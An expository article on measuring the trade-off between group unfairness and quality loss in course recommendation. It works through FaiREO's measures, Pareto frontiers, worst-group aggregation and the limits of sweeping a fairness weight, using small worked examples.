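# Tracing the trade-off between unfairness and quality loss in ranked recommendation by varying a fairness weight

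## Ranked recommendation, groups of users and the Pareto frontier

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to read through. Shops, music services and job boards run such systems, as do universities, which recommend courses for students to take next semester. A system that evens out what it offers to different groups will often have to give some people items that suit them a little less well, and some fairness research tries to measure how much less.

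### From scores to lists

Most recommenders first estimate a score for how well each item suits each user, then sort each user's items by score and show the k highest. The scores usually come from past behaviour. In collaborative filtering, one of the most common approaches, the system predicts that a person will like what similar people liked. Rampisela (2025) notes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that k is typically between 1 and 20 because screens have limited room.

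*FaiREO* (Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis, 2021) studies course recommendation, partly with data on computer science students at the University of Minnesota. The recommender fills a table that has one row for each student and one column for each course. Each cell holds a score, which is set to zero if the student has already taken the course. Polyzou and colleagues set k to five, so each student sees a top-scored list of the five highest-scoring courses in their row. No other five courses have a higher total, so no student can do better, judged by the scores. Polyzou and colleagues make the large assumption that the scores accurately reflect a student's level, background and knowledge.

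### Best lists, unequal opportunities

In a hypothetical department of 60 men and 40 women, a course needs a score above 0.75 to make any student's top five. A programming course scores 0.77 for each man and 0.74 for each woman. Because each list is cut off at k = 5, this gap of 0.03 means that all of the men see the course and none of the women do. Each list is still the best one available for the student who receives it.

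Polyzou and colleagues illustrate the problem with Anna, a computer science student whose university's recommender rarely shows coding classes to women. One of those classes could have given her the experience that a software job requires. They treat a recommendation as an opportunity, because a student who sees a course can read about it and consider it, which she might not have done otherwise. On this view, Anna has lost an opportunity even if she would have turned the class down.

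The scores for women may be lower because the data are skewed. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017), which also uses course recommendation as its example, notes that women earned only 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010, so men supply most of the ratings for its courses. The paper distinguishes two distortions. Population imbalance means that the data contain few women who enjoy technical subjects. Observation bias means that women rarely rate technical courses, possibly because nobody recommends those courses to them, so the system has little chance to learn which women would have liked them. Yao and Huang tested the effect of both by simulating 400 students and 300 courses with known tastes and training a standard collaborative-filtering model on a sample of the ratings. Each distortion made the prediction errors more unequal between groups, and the two together had the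 largest effect, even though every simulated rating reflected the student's true taste.

The other possibility is that tastes do differ between groups on average. Yao and Huang argue that a rule demanding equal rates of recommendation makes sense only if preferences are unrelated to group membership, and that enforcing it when they are related may badly damage the recommendations. Polyzou and colleagues partly address this objection. By default, they aim to give each group a share of every course's recommendations equal to its share of the student body, but a department can set other target shares, even for individual courses. People can still disagree about which targets to set.

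Recommenders built on language models also recommend different things to different groups. In the tests of *Where Should I Study?* (2025), models recommending degree programmes steered men towards engineering and women towards social policy, and women still received many social-policy suggestions when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background. The difference can also run against the stereotype. *From Interests to Insights* (2024) reports a course recommender that suggested a highly technical mathematics course more often to women and a more conceptual course on AI more often to men. Some courses that matched the query almost perfectly acted as strong "attractors", while weaker matches were more sensitive to how the query began. This fits the invented department above, where a small shift in score can move courses near the cut-off in or out.

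### Fairness to whom

Anna's complaint is about user-side fairness, which concerns the people who receive recommendations. Item-side fairness concerns the recommended items or their providers. The distinction goes back to *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017), which illustrates both sides with a job board. Men and women with similar qualifications should see jobs of similar rank and salary, and jobs at minority-owned businesses should reach good candidates as often as other jobs do. At a university, a small department whose seminars never appear in anyone's list would have an item-side complaint.

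FaiREO is a user-side method, although it counts course by course. It checks how each course's recommendations divide among the groups of students. A course that appears in only ten lists passes if those ten students come from the groups in the right proportions. An item-side method would examine the number of lists itself.

Fairness can also apply to groups or to individuals. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define similarity for each task. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, note that two people may be similar as college applicants but not as borrowers. Group fairness sorts people, usually by an attribute such as gender, race or age, and compares what the groups get. It is easier to apply but cruder. A system could meet the women's share of a programming course by showing it to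 the women it suits least. Counting shares would not reveal this, but measuring recommendation quality would, at least in part, because those women have lower scores for the course. Rampisela notes that recommendations can look fair by gender and by age but still be very unfair to particular combinations of the two. This is a reason to treat each combination as a separate group, as Polyzou and colleagues do when they have several attributes.

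Groups can also receive equally good lists with very different contents. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, describe a job board that serves one group better on administrative posts and the other better on managerial ones, so the gaps cancel in the overall figure. Anna's department could do the same with theory and programming courses. Polyzou and colleagues therefore keep two measures. Unfairness is about who gets offered what, and quality loss is about how far each group's lists fall below the top-scored ones.

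### Position and exposure

Users look mostly at the top of a list, so an item benefits from its position as well as from being included. Exposure is the attention an item can expect, given how often it appears and how high. One computes it by giving each position a weight, with larger weights nearer the top, and adding up the weights of the positions the item occupies. If the system draws its rankings at random, each weight is multiplied by the probability that the item lands in that position.

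Small differences in score can produce large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a site that ranks six job applicants for employers. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The average gap between the groups is only 0.03, but sorting by score puts all the men first. If exposure at position j is 1/log₂(1 + j), a common choice, the men average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30%, which is close to the difference between the two averages. As a proportion of the men's exposure, it is about 45%.

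Some methods weight items by rank, while others treat a list as a set, in which an item is either present or absent. FaiREO treats lists as sets, so a course in fifth place counts as much as one in first. This simplification seems tolerable with five courses on one screen, but a recommender could place the programming course first for every man and last for every woman and still be scored as perfectly fair.

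### Dominance, the frontier and the ideal point

Once unfairness and quality loss are numbers, any assignment of lists to students becomes a point in a plane, and on both axes lower is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a department had only five possible assignments:

```
unfairness (%)
 20 A
 18 |
 16 |
 14 |
 12 |                           E
 10 |
  8 |       B
  6 |                       C
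  4 |
  2 |
  0 *---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---D
    0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   quality loss (%)
```

Point A, the top-scored lists, has no quality loss and 20% unfairness. Point D has no unfairness and a 9% quality loss. Point B has a 2% quality loss and 8% unfairness, and point C has 6% on both measures. One solution dominates another when it is at least as good on both and strictly better on at least one. B and C both dominate point E, which has a 7% quality loss and 12% unfairness, so E is a poor choice whatever one's priorities. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because B has less quality loss and C has less unfairness.

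The Pareto frontier is the set of solutions that no feasible solution dominates, in this case A, B, C and D. Moving from one of these to another reduces either unfairness or quality loss and increases the other. Dominance therefore cannot rank them, and someone has to decide how much quality to give up for a given reduction in unfairness.

The asterisk at (0,0) marks the ideal point, where no group suffers unfairness or quality loss. Textbooks tend to define it more generally. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) takes the lowest value that each objective can reach separately and combines them into one point. With FaiREO's default targets, both definitions give the same point, because zero unfairness is always possible if quality is ignored, for example by showing every student the same five courses. With other targets, the definitions can differ. If the department with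 60 men and 40 women wanted every course's recommendations to split evenly between the sexes, no assignment could achieve this, since the men have 300 places to fill and the women 200. The lowest attainable unfairness would then be above zero. "Ideal point" will mean (0,0) throughout.

Reaching zero on each axis separately is much easier than reaching zero on both together. Quality loss is zero only when every student's list has the highest possible total score. Unless some courses tie, only the top-scored lists meet this condition, so (0,0) is attainable only if those lists are already fair. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) calls this ideal the "utopia point" and describes it as generally unattainable, though it is common to pick the frontier solution closest to it. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness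 and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, are wary of this practice because the utopia point may be unrealistic for a given dataset or pair of measures.

### The frontier and the trade-off curve

The scores, the groups, the length of the lists and the two measures determine the frontier, whether or not anyone finds it. Usually nobody can compute it in full, because there are too many possible lists. One of the Minnesota datasets has 188 students and 59 courses. A single student has about five million possible lists of five, and the number of possible assignments for all the students together has some 1,260 digits. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, make a similar calculation for a catalogue of only 100 items and lists of ten. One user has about 17 trillion possible lists, and a machine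 that checked 100,000 a minute would need around 323 years to check them all.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues build their frontier from held-out data on what users chose, so one frontier can be used to compare any number of recommenders. But FaiREO defines quality by a single recommender's scores, so a different recommender would have a different frontier.

Researchers can plot a trade-off curve, which consists of the points that a particular method finds when they run it several times with different priorities. Suppose that a method applied to the five assignments above returns A, then E, then D. Its curve suggests that cutting unfairness from 20% to 12% requires a 7% loss in quality, but B has less unfairness than E and loses only 2%. A second method that found A, B and D would produce a much more encouraging curve for the same students and courses. Every feasible point either lies on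 the frontier or is dominated by a point that does, so a curve can overstate the quality loss that fairness requires but cannot understate it, as long as one accepts the scores and the measures.

To produce such a curve, Polyzou and colleagues search for the lists that minimize a weighted sum of unfairness and quality loss, with weight α on unfairness and 1 − α on quality loss. They sweep α from 0.1 to 0.9, and each run gives one point on the plot. Interpreting these points requires separating the quality loss that the students' scores make unavoidable from the loss due to the search itself or to considering only lists that minimize a weighted sum.

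## Measuring unfairness and quality loss for the worst-off group

For each group, Polyzou and colleagues calculate how far its recommendations depart from a fair distribution and how much score it loses. They plot only the largest value of each measure across the groups, with one measure on each axis.

### Unfairness within a group

Suppose that group p contains n_p of the n students and that each student sees k courses. For a course j, n(j) is the number of students who see it and n_p(j) is the number of those who belong to group p. The fair share x(j,p) is the proportion of the course's recommendations that ought to go to group p. The group's unfairness is then:

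```
o_p = 1/(n_p × k)  ×  Σ_j  n(j) × | n_p(j)/n(j) − x(j,p) |
```

The expression between the bars is the gap between the group's actual share of the course and its fair share. Multiplying by n(j) turns that gap into a number of recommendations, so a course 60 students see counts for more than one three students see. The sum covers every course that someone sees. Dividing by n_p × k, the number of recommendations the group receives, makes groups of different sizes comparable.

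In the same department of 60 men and 40 women, all of the men see the programming course, all of the women see a statistics course instead, and the other four courses in the lists are the same for everyone. If each group's fair share of a course's recommendations equals its share of the students, the women should have 24 of the 60 programming recommendations but have none. They should have 16 of the 40 statistics recommendations but have all 40, which is 24 too many. The two gaps add up to 48, and the women receive 200 recommendations, so their unfairness is 24%. The men's gaps also add up to 48, but the men receive 300 recommendations, so their unfairness is 16%.

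With only two groups, any excess in one is a shortage of the same size in the other. The smaller group therefore always has the higher percentage, and two groups of equal size always tie. The formula also uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish an excess from a shortage. If all the women saw programming and all the men saw statistics, the women would still be the group "most affected", at 24%, even if everyone wanted programming.

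Polyzou and colleagues describe o_p as the fraction of a group's recommendations that introduce unfairness. That description is slightly imprecise because o_p counts a misplaced recommendation twice, as an excess in one course and a shortage in another. When each group's fair share matches its share of the student body, o_p can be at most 2(1 − n_p/n). This maximum is 100% for a group that makes up half of the students and almost 200% for a very small group.

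The measure is also unstable for small groups. In one of the Minnesota datasets, students who transferred from other colleges make up 6% of 188 students, or about 11 people, who receive 55 recommendations in total. Replacing a single course in one of their lists can change the group's unfairness by more than three percentage points. In the largest group, which has 76% of the students, the same replacement changes unfairness by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

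### Choosing the fair distribution

The formula needs a fair share for every course and group, and each course's shares must add up to one. Polyzou and colleagues use a population-driven distribution by default, which sets x(j,p) = n_p/n for every course. Alternatively, a coarse-grained distribution applies one chosen set of shares to all courses, and a fine-grained distribution uses separate shares for each course. The fine-grained version is the most flexible, but someone has to know enough about every course to choose its shares.

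The paper describes the coarse-grained version as potentially less strict and more likely to be achieved in practice. But if every course has the same target shares and these differ from the population shares, no assignment can meet them exactly, as with the even split between 60 men and 40 women. The women would need 250 recommendations but receive only 200. The missing 50 are 25% of what they receive, so no point on the plot could show unfairness below 25%.

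A department that wants women to have half of the programming recommendations needs a fine-grained distribution with a lower target for women in some other courses, because the targets have to balance once each course is weighted by how often it is recommended. The system's output determines that frequency, so the weights aren't known in advance. Polyzou and colleagues use population-driven shares in their experiments, which avoids this problem.

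### Quality loss within a group

For quality, let y(i,j) be the score of course j for student i. Adding up the scores of all the courses in the group's top-scored lists gives a total T_p. Adding up the scores of the courses that the group's students actually receive gives another total, S_p. The quality loss is the proportion of the first total that has gone:

```
q_p = (T_p − S_p) / T_p
```

The quality loss cannot be negative, because no list has a higher total score than the student's top-scored list. Dividing by T_p keeps the loss from depending on the group's size or on whether its scores are generally high or low.

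The formula adds up the group's scores before dividing, so the result is the same whichever student bears the loss. In a group of two students whose top-scored lists total 4.5 and 1.5, a loss of 0.3 for either student gives a group loss of 0.3/6, or 5%. *Equity by Design* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) uses a similar measure for customers of online marketplaces, but calculates each person's percentage loss first and then averages. By that measure, the group's loss is 3.3% if the first student loses 0.3 and 10% if the second does. Averaging percentages gives more weight to losses for people whose top-scored lists have lower totals, while FaiREO's measure weights every point of score equally.

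The percentages also depend on the zero point of the score scale. Doubling every score leaves q_p unchanged, but adding a positive constant to every score shrinks it, because the total grows while the difference stays the same. For example, if two recommendations have a total score of 1.8, a loss of 0.1 is 5.6%. Adding 1 to each score raises the total to 3.8, and the same loss becomes 2.6%. A 5% quality loss from one recommender therefore may not be comparable with a 5% loss from another.

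### From a list of groups to one point

To combine the groups, Polyzou and colleagues take a norm of each list, which is a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. The l-norm raises each entry to the power l, adds up the results and takes the l-th root. With l = 1 it is the plain sum. As l grows, the largest entry matters more and more, and in the limit, the L∞ norm, it is the only entry that matters:

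```
O = max over groups of o_p
Q = max over groups of q_p
```

This makes each coordinate an upper bound for every group. If O is 10%, every group's unfairness is 10% or less, and if Q is 3%, no group has lost more than 3% of its score. An average doesn't provide this bound, because it can be low even when one group loses heavily. Polyzou and colleagues choose the L∞ norm for this reason, calling it strict and saying that it limits the worst case.

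The two maxima can come from different groups. Suppose the department moves 30 of the 60 men from programming to statistics and leaves the women's lists unchanged. Unfairness falls to 12% for the women and 8% for the men, so O is 12%, the women's figure. Q is the men's quality loss, because only their lists changed. The resulting point therefore combines the women's unfairness with the men's quality loss.

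### Four students and two courses

In a small example, groups A and B have two students each. Each student sees one course, either X or Y, so k = 1. Each group should receive half of each course's recommendations.

| Student | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The top-scored lists recommend X to both students in group A and Y to both students in group B. A fair split would give each group one of X's two recommendations and one of Y's. Group A gets both of X's and none of Y's, a gap of 1 for each item. The gaps add up to 2, and the group receives 2 recommendations, so its unfairness is 100%. Group B's unfairness is also 100%. No student has lost any score, so quality loss is 0 and the point is (0, 100%).

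Moving student A1 from X to Y loses the least quality, because Y scores only 0.1 less than X for A1. After that move, only A2 sees X, and the other three students see Y. Group A's fair share is 0.5 recommendations of X and 1.5 of Y. It gets one of each, so both gaps are 0.5 and unfairness is 50%. Group A's quality falls by 0.1 from 1.8, a loss of 5.6%.

Moving B1 to X as well lowers group B's quality from 1.8 to 1.65, a loss of 8.3%. Each course now goes to one student from each group, so unfairness is zero.

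| Assignment | q_A | q_B | Q | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored lists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A1 moves to Y | 5.6% | 0 | 5.6% | 50% |
| A1 moves to Y, B1 moves to X | 5.6% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 |

Four students with two options each have 16 possible assignments, and these three form the Pareto frontier. Five other assignments also have zero unfairness, but their quality losses are at least 22.2%. Giving everyone Y, for example, has a loss of 27.8%. Moving only B1 also results in 50% unfairness, but its loss is 8.3%, the same as moving both A1 and B1, which reduces unfairness to zero.

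Defining Q as the larger of the two groups' losses affects how large each step's quality loss looks. The first step raises Q by 5.6 points. The second raises it by only 2.8 points, although group B loses 8.3%, because Q doesn't rise until group B's loss exceeds the 5.6 points group A has already lost. If Q were the average of the two losses, it would rise by 2.8 points in the first step and 4.2 in the second, so the second increase would be larger. The same assignments are on the frontier under both definitions, but the frontier's shape differs, which affects which assignments a fairness weight can select.

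### What other summaries reward

An invented department with four groups of equal size shows how much depends on the choice of summary. It is considering four plans, which have these quality losses:

| Plan | Loss of each group (%) | Mean | Maximum | Variance | Gini index | Mean of worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | **2.5** | 10 | 18.8 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.75 | 8 | 9.2 | 0.48 | **4.5** |
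| 3 | 4, 6, 7, 7 | 6 | **7** | 1.5 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | **0** | **0** | 9 |

The mean depends only on the total loss, so it is lowest for Plan 1, even though one group bears all of that loss. The maximum depends only on the worst-off group's loss, so it is lowest for Plan 3, which cuts the largest loss from 8% to 7% but considerably increases the losses of the other three groups. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) uses the term "least misery" for the equivalent measure for benefits, which is the lowest benefit that anyone receives.

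Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures only how equal the losses are. It is lowest for Plan 4, even though every group does worse there than in Plan 3. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) rules out this kind of result with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that the combined measure not improve when losses rise. The mean and the maximum satisfy this axiom, but variance alone does not. Adding the mean to a measure of spread helps, but the result then depends on the weight given to the spread.

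The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, adds up the differences between all pairs and divides by the total. For G groups with losses q_1 to q_G:

```
Gini = Σ_p Σ_r | q_p − q_r |  /  ( 2 × G × Σ_p q_p )
```

The Gini index is also lowest for Plan 4. When applied to losses, the index can improve when every group loses more, because it divides the differences between groups by the total loss. Adding 5 percentage points to every group's loss in Plan 1 leaves the differences unchanged but increases the total, so the index falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, point out that because of this division, minimizing the Gini index does not generally give Pareto-optimal solutions. They note that the problem disappears when the index measures how exposure is spread over items, because the total exposure is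 then constant.

Do and Usunier instead sort people from worst-off to best-off and add up their benefits, using weights that never increase from one person to the next. If all the weights are positive, maximizing this sum ensures that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Equal weights give the mean, while putting all the weight on the first person counts only the worst-off person's benefit.

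Real systems can also look fair because they serve every group badly. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) compared eight recommenders, built from four language models with two prompts each, on music listeners in 29 groups. They scored the lists from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the artists that users later played. The recommender with the lowest standard deviation between groups (the square root of the variance), 0.091, also had the lowest average quality, 0.198, and its worst-served quarter of groups averaged 0.043. Another recommender had a higher standard deviation, 0.130, but its average quality was 0.463 and its worst-served quarter averaged 0.273. The Gini index favoured this second recommender because it was calculated from quality rather than loss, so dividing by the total favoured the system with higher quality.

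Measuring only the worst-served groups can fail to distinguish between recommenders. In the same study, Rampisela and colleagues also divided job seekers into 36 groups, some with only one member. The worst-served quarter of groups scored zero under every recommender.

#### Conditional value at risk

The last column of the table is an example of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst tail of a distribution. Here, it averages the losses of the worst-off fraction 1 − β of the groups, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0 it is the mean loss over all groups, and as β approaches 1 it becomes the largest group loss. Williamson and Menon connect the mean with John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who cares about the average, and the maximum with John Rawls's maximin principle, which puts the worst-off first.

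At β = 0.5, the measure is lowest for Plan 2. It is lower than for Plan 1 because the largest loss is smaller, and lower than for Plan 3 because only one group has a large loss, not two. One can also calculate it without sorting the groups, by trying different thresholds ρ:

```
CVaR_β = min over ρ of { ρ + 1/(1 − β) × average of max(q_p − ρ, 0) }
```

For Plan 2, the best threshold is 1%. Only the fourth group exceeds it, by 7 percentage points, so the average excess across the four groups is 7/4, or 1.75 points. Multiplying this by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and adding the threshold gives 4.5%. This form is useful for optimization because it uses one extra variable, the threshold, instead of a list whose order keeps changing.

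The measure differs from the maximum only if there are enough groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) shows that with G equally weighted groups, the two are the same once β reaches 1 − 1/G. For the three groups in the Minnesota data, that means any β of two thirds or more. Seputis and colleagues compare ways of solving their problem at β = 0.95 on Amazon data, where they divide customers into 18 groups. The worst 5% is less than one group out of 18, so in those tests they were in effect minimizing the maximum.

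Another option is to weight groups by size, so that the tail is a share of people rather than of groups. The worst-off tenth of the Minnesota students could then include all the transfer students, who make up 6%, and part of the next most affected group. A very small group would have less influence on the result, but also less protection.

### When rank matters

FaiREO's formulas ignore the order of the courses in a list. Seputis and colleagues deliberately ignore order too, to separate the choice of which items to show from the choice of where to put them. If users mostly look at the top of the list, the measures of unfairness and quality loss both need position weights.

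For quality, the usual choice is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, convert an item's relevance score r into a gain of 2^r − 1, divide it by log₂(1 + position), and add up the results for the first k positions. They then divide the total for the new list by the total for the original list:

```
DCG  = Σ_i (2^r(i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1)
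NDCG = DCG of the new list / DCG of the original list
```

The ratio is 1 if the list is unchanged or if only items with equal scores have changed places. One minus the ratio is a rank-weighted version of quality loss.

Suppose a woman's five highest-scoring courses score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and the system replaces the fifth with programming, which scores 0.74 for her. FaiREO's measure gives a loss of 0.02 out of 4.09, or 0.5%, wherever programming appears in her list. The loss in NDCG is 0.4% if programming takes fifth place. If programming takes first place, where she is most likely to notice it, and pushes the other courses down, the loss is 4.6%, more than ten times as large.

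Fairness can be measured by exposure instead of a count of recommendations. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a user's attention falls by a constant factor γ from each position to the next, so an item in position i receives exposure γ^(i−1). One of the paper's six measures covers the exposure of individual items to groups of users, which is very close to the kind of fairness FaiREO addresses. On a job site, it measures whether qualified women and qualified men are equally likely to come across a given job. The measure averages the squared difference between actual and target exposure over all items and groups.

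Besides using rank, this measure differs from o_p in two ways. It averages over groups, so small gaps for the other groups can obscure a large gap for one, although squaring gives large gaps extra weight. It also compares levels of exposure rather than shares. A course that appears in only ten lists can pass FaiREO's check, but Wu and colleagues' measure would show a gap for every group if the target were for many more students to see the course.

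One can also keep o_p and replace each count with a sum of position weights. For example, FaiREO gives a perfect fairness score to the recommender that shows programming first to every man and fifth to every woman. With γ = 0.8, fifth place has a weight of 0.41, so the 40 women get 16.4 of the 76.4 units of exposure to programming. Their fair share would be 30.6. The gap of 14.2, from this one course, is 10.5% of the exposure in all the women's lists. With γ = 0.5, which models less patient users, the gap is 29%. A rank-weighted measure is therefore only as accurate as its model of how people read, and any plot of one should specify that model.

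### As good as before

A quality loss of zero means that every group's lists score as highly as the top-scored lists, but those lists may still be poor. A recommender that assigned scores at random would also have zero quality loss until someone changed its lists. Biega and colleagues explicitly treat the system's own scores as the truth because they want to measure how far a new ranking departs from the old one. Researchers traditionally judge a ranking against relevance labels supplied by people. Polyzou and colleagues also assume that the system's scores are accurate.

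If the scores are wrong, Q can be too high or too low. Suppose B2 in the four-student example would benefit as much from X as from Y, but the recommender scores X at only 0.4 because it has few ratings of X from students like her. This is the observation bias that Yao and Huang simulated. Giving her X would do her no harm, but it would add 27.8 percentage points to group B's measured loss. If the recommender instead overestimated how well a replacement course suited her, the measured loss would be too small.

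Measuring each group from its own starting point also hides differences between the starting points. Halving all of group B's scores would not change q_B. Polyzou and colleagues see no underlying reason why a group of students should lack suitable courses, and conclude that the top-scored lists will be about equally good for every group. If they are not, the group with the largest loss may not be the group with the worst recommendations. A group whose lists fall from excellent to very good would determine Q even if another group's lists were poor from the start, as long as those lists did not get worse.

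## What the fairness weight does and which trade-offs it can find

Written out, the weighted sum that FaiREO minimizes is:

```
V = α × O + (1 − α) × Q
```

Wei and Niethammer (2021) point out in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that almost all methods that build fairness into a model's training minimize error plus some multiple of unfairness. This sum turns a problem with two goals into an ordinary problem with one.

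The fairness weight α works more like an exchange rate between unfairness and quality than a measure of how important fairness is. Removing one percentage point of unfairness lowers V by α, and losing one point of quality raises it by 1 − α. A trade therefore lowers V only if it removes more than (1 − α)/α points of unfairness for each point of quality lost. This threshold is one point at α = 0.5, nine points at α = 0.1, and a ninth of a point at α = 0.9.

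### Sliding a line towards the origin

With quality loss on the horizontal axis and unfairness on the vertical one, all points with the same V lie on a straight line:

```
O = V/α − ((1 − α)/α) × Q
```

The slope is −(1 − α)/α, so it depends only on the weight. Lowering V slides the line towards the origin without tilting it. To minimize V, one slides the line inwards until it reaches the last feasible point it can touch, which is the solution. A small α makes the line steep and leads to a solution with little quality loss, while a large α makes it flat and leads to one with little unfairness.

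The five invented assignments plotted earlier were A at (0, 20%), B at (2%, 8%), C at (6%, 6%), D at (9%, 0) and E, which was dominated. Sweeping the fairness weight from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 returns A once, then B three times, then D five times. The sweep never returns C, although C is on the Pareto frontier, because at every weight the line reaches B or D before it reaches C.

### What exact minimization guarantees

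If α is strictly between 0 and 1, every exact solution lies on the frontier. Because both weights are positive, any assignment that dominated a solution would have a lower V, so that solution would not minimize V.

The guarantee covers only the two numbers in the sum. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained classifiers on employment data with fairness penalties of different sizes, then plotted the prediction loss for men against the loss for women. Many of the models were far from the frontier for those two losses, so another model could have reduced the loss for one sex without increasing it for the other. Something similar can happen with FaiREO, because minimizing V gives no reason to reduce the loss of any group except the most degraded one.

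Raising the weight also never raises unfairness and never lowers quality loss. To prove this, let s be a solution at weight α and t a solution at a larger weight β. Write ΔO for the unfairness of t minus that of s, and ΔQ for the same difference in quality loss. Then:

```
α × ΔO + (1 − α) × ΔQ ≥ 0     since t cannot beat s at weight α
β × ΔO + (1 − β) × ΔQ ≤ 0     since s cannot beat t at weight β
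```

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives (β − α)(ΔO − ΔQ) ≤ 0, so ΔO is at most ΔQ. If ΔO were positive, ΔQ would also be positive, which would contradict the lower line. So ΔO is zero or negative, and the upper line then implies that ΔQ is zero or positive. The proof assumes exact minimization but nothing about the groups, the scores, or the shape of the feasible set. A search that stops early can violate both guarantees, and the violation is sometimes visible in the plot.

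Because unfairness changes monotonically with the weight, we can search for the weight that gives a chosen level of unfairness. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) do this for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people. They solve the problem at a weight in the middle of the range, check whether the result is fair enough, and discard the half of the range that cannot contain the target. Ten such steps shrink the range to less than a thousandth of its original width.

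#### Ties at 0 and 1

At α = 1, V measures only unfairness. In the four-student example, six assignments have zero unfairness, with quality losses from 8.3% to 36.1%, and an algorithm that minimizes V may return any of them. Polyzou and colleagues warn that lists chosen this way could be worse than random ones. At α = 0, V measures only quality loss. This does no harm if each student has only one top-scored list, but if two courses tie for fifth place, one choice may be fairer than the other. Biega and colleagues note that their own method can likewise reorder tied items to reduce unfairness, even when it permits no quality loss.

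One remedy is lexicographic optimization, which minimizes the more important measure first and then uses the other to break ties. Another is to keep a small weight on the less important measure. When there are finitely many assignments, some weight close enough to 1 gives the same answer as the lexicographic method.

In *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a user assigning couriers to food orders asked a language-model agent for the smallest possible delivery delay. The agent put a weight of 0.8 on delay, which gave 288 minutes, and then 0.9, which gave 285. When the user explicitly asked for the lexicographic method, the delay was again 285 minutes. This solution had a pickup delay of 10 minutes, compared with 4 in the previous one, and the two were equal on the other two measures. Exact lexicographic optimization could not have produced the worse solution, because pickup delay was the last tie-breaker.

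### Sweeping the four-student example

The four-student example has three frontier assignments. Call the top-scored lists T, at (0, 100%). Moving only A1 gives M, at (5.6%, 50%), and moving both A1 and B1 gives F, at (8.3%, 0). Their values of V, in percentage points, are:

| α | T | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **5.0** | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 1/13 (about 0.077) | **7.7** | 9.0 | **7.7** |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | **7.5** |
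| 0.5 | 50.0 | 27.8 | **4.2** |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 45.6 | **0.8** |

T is best when the fairness weight is below 1/13, and F is best when it is above. Polyzou and colleagues' nine weights start at 0.1, so on this example they would all return F, and the trade-off curve would be a single point. Even trying every possible weight would return only T and F.

```
unfairness (%)
100 T
 90 |  .
 80 |      .
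 70 |         .
 60 |            .
 50 |                .    M
 40 |                   .
 30 |                      .
 20 |                          .
 10 |                             .
  0 *---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+F--+
    0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   quality loss (%)
```

The dotted line joins T and F. At a quality loss of 5.6%, it passes through 33% unfairness, below M's 50%. Any line sliding towards the origin reaches M before it reaches at least one of T and F. M is therefore an unsupported point, Ceyhan's term for a frontier point that no weighted sum can produce.

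No value of α selects M, because going from T to M removes nine points of unfairness per point of quality lost, while going from M to F removes 18. Any department willing to accept the quality loss of the first step should be even more willing to accept that of the second. But a department might have good reasons to stop at M. For example, it might have promised that no group would lose more than 6% of its score, and α cannot represent that limit.

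M is unsupported because Q is the larger of the two groups' losses, and by that measure the second step removes more unfairness per point of quality lost than the first. If Q were the average of the two losses, the first step would remove 18 points of unfairness per point of quality lost, and the second only 12. M would then be the best assignment for weights between 1/19 and 1/13 (roughly 0.053 to 0.077). A sweep starting at 0.1 would still miss it, but a finer sweep that included a weight in that range would find it.

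Engineers have known about this limitation at least since *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). It also prevents the search for a target level of unfairness from working. If the department wanted unfairness of at most 60%, repeatedly halving the range of weights would close in on 1/13, with 100% unfairness on one side and zero on the other. M would meet the requirement with less quality loss than F, but the search would never find it.

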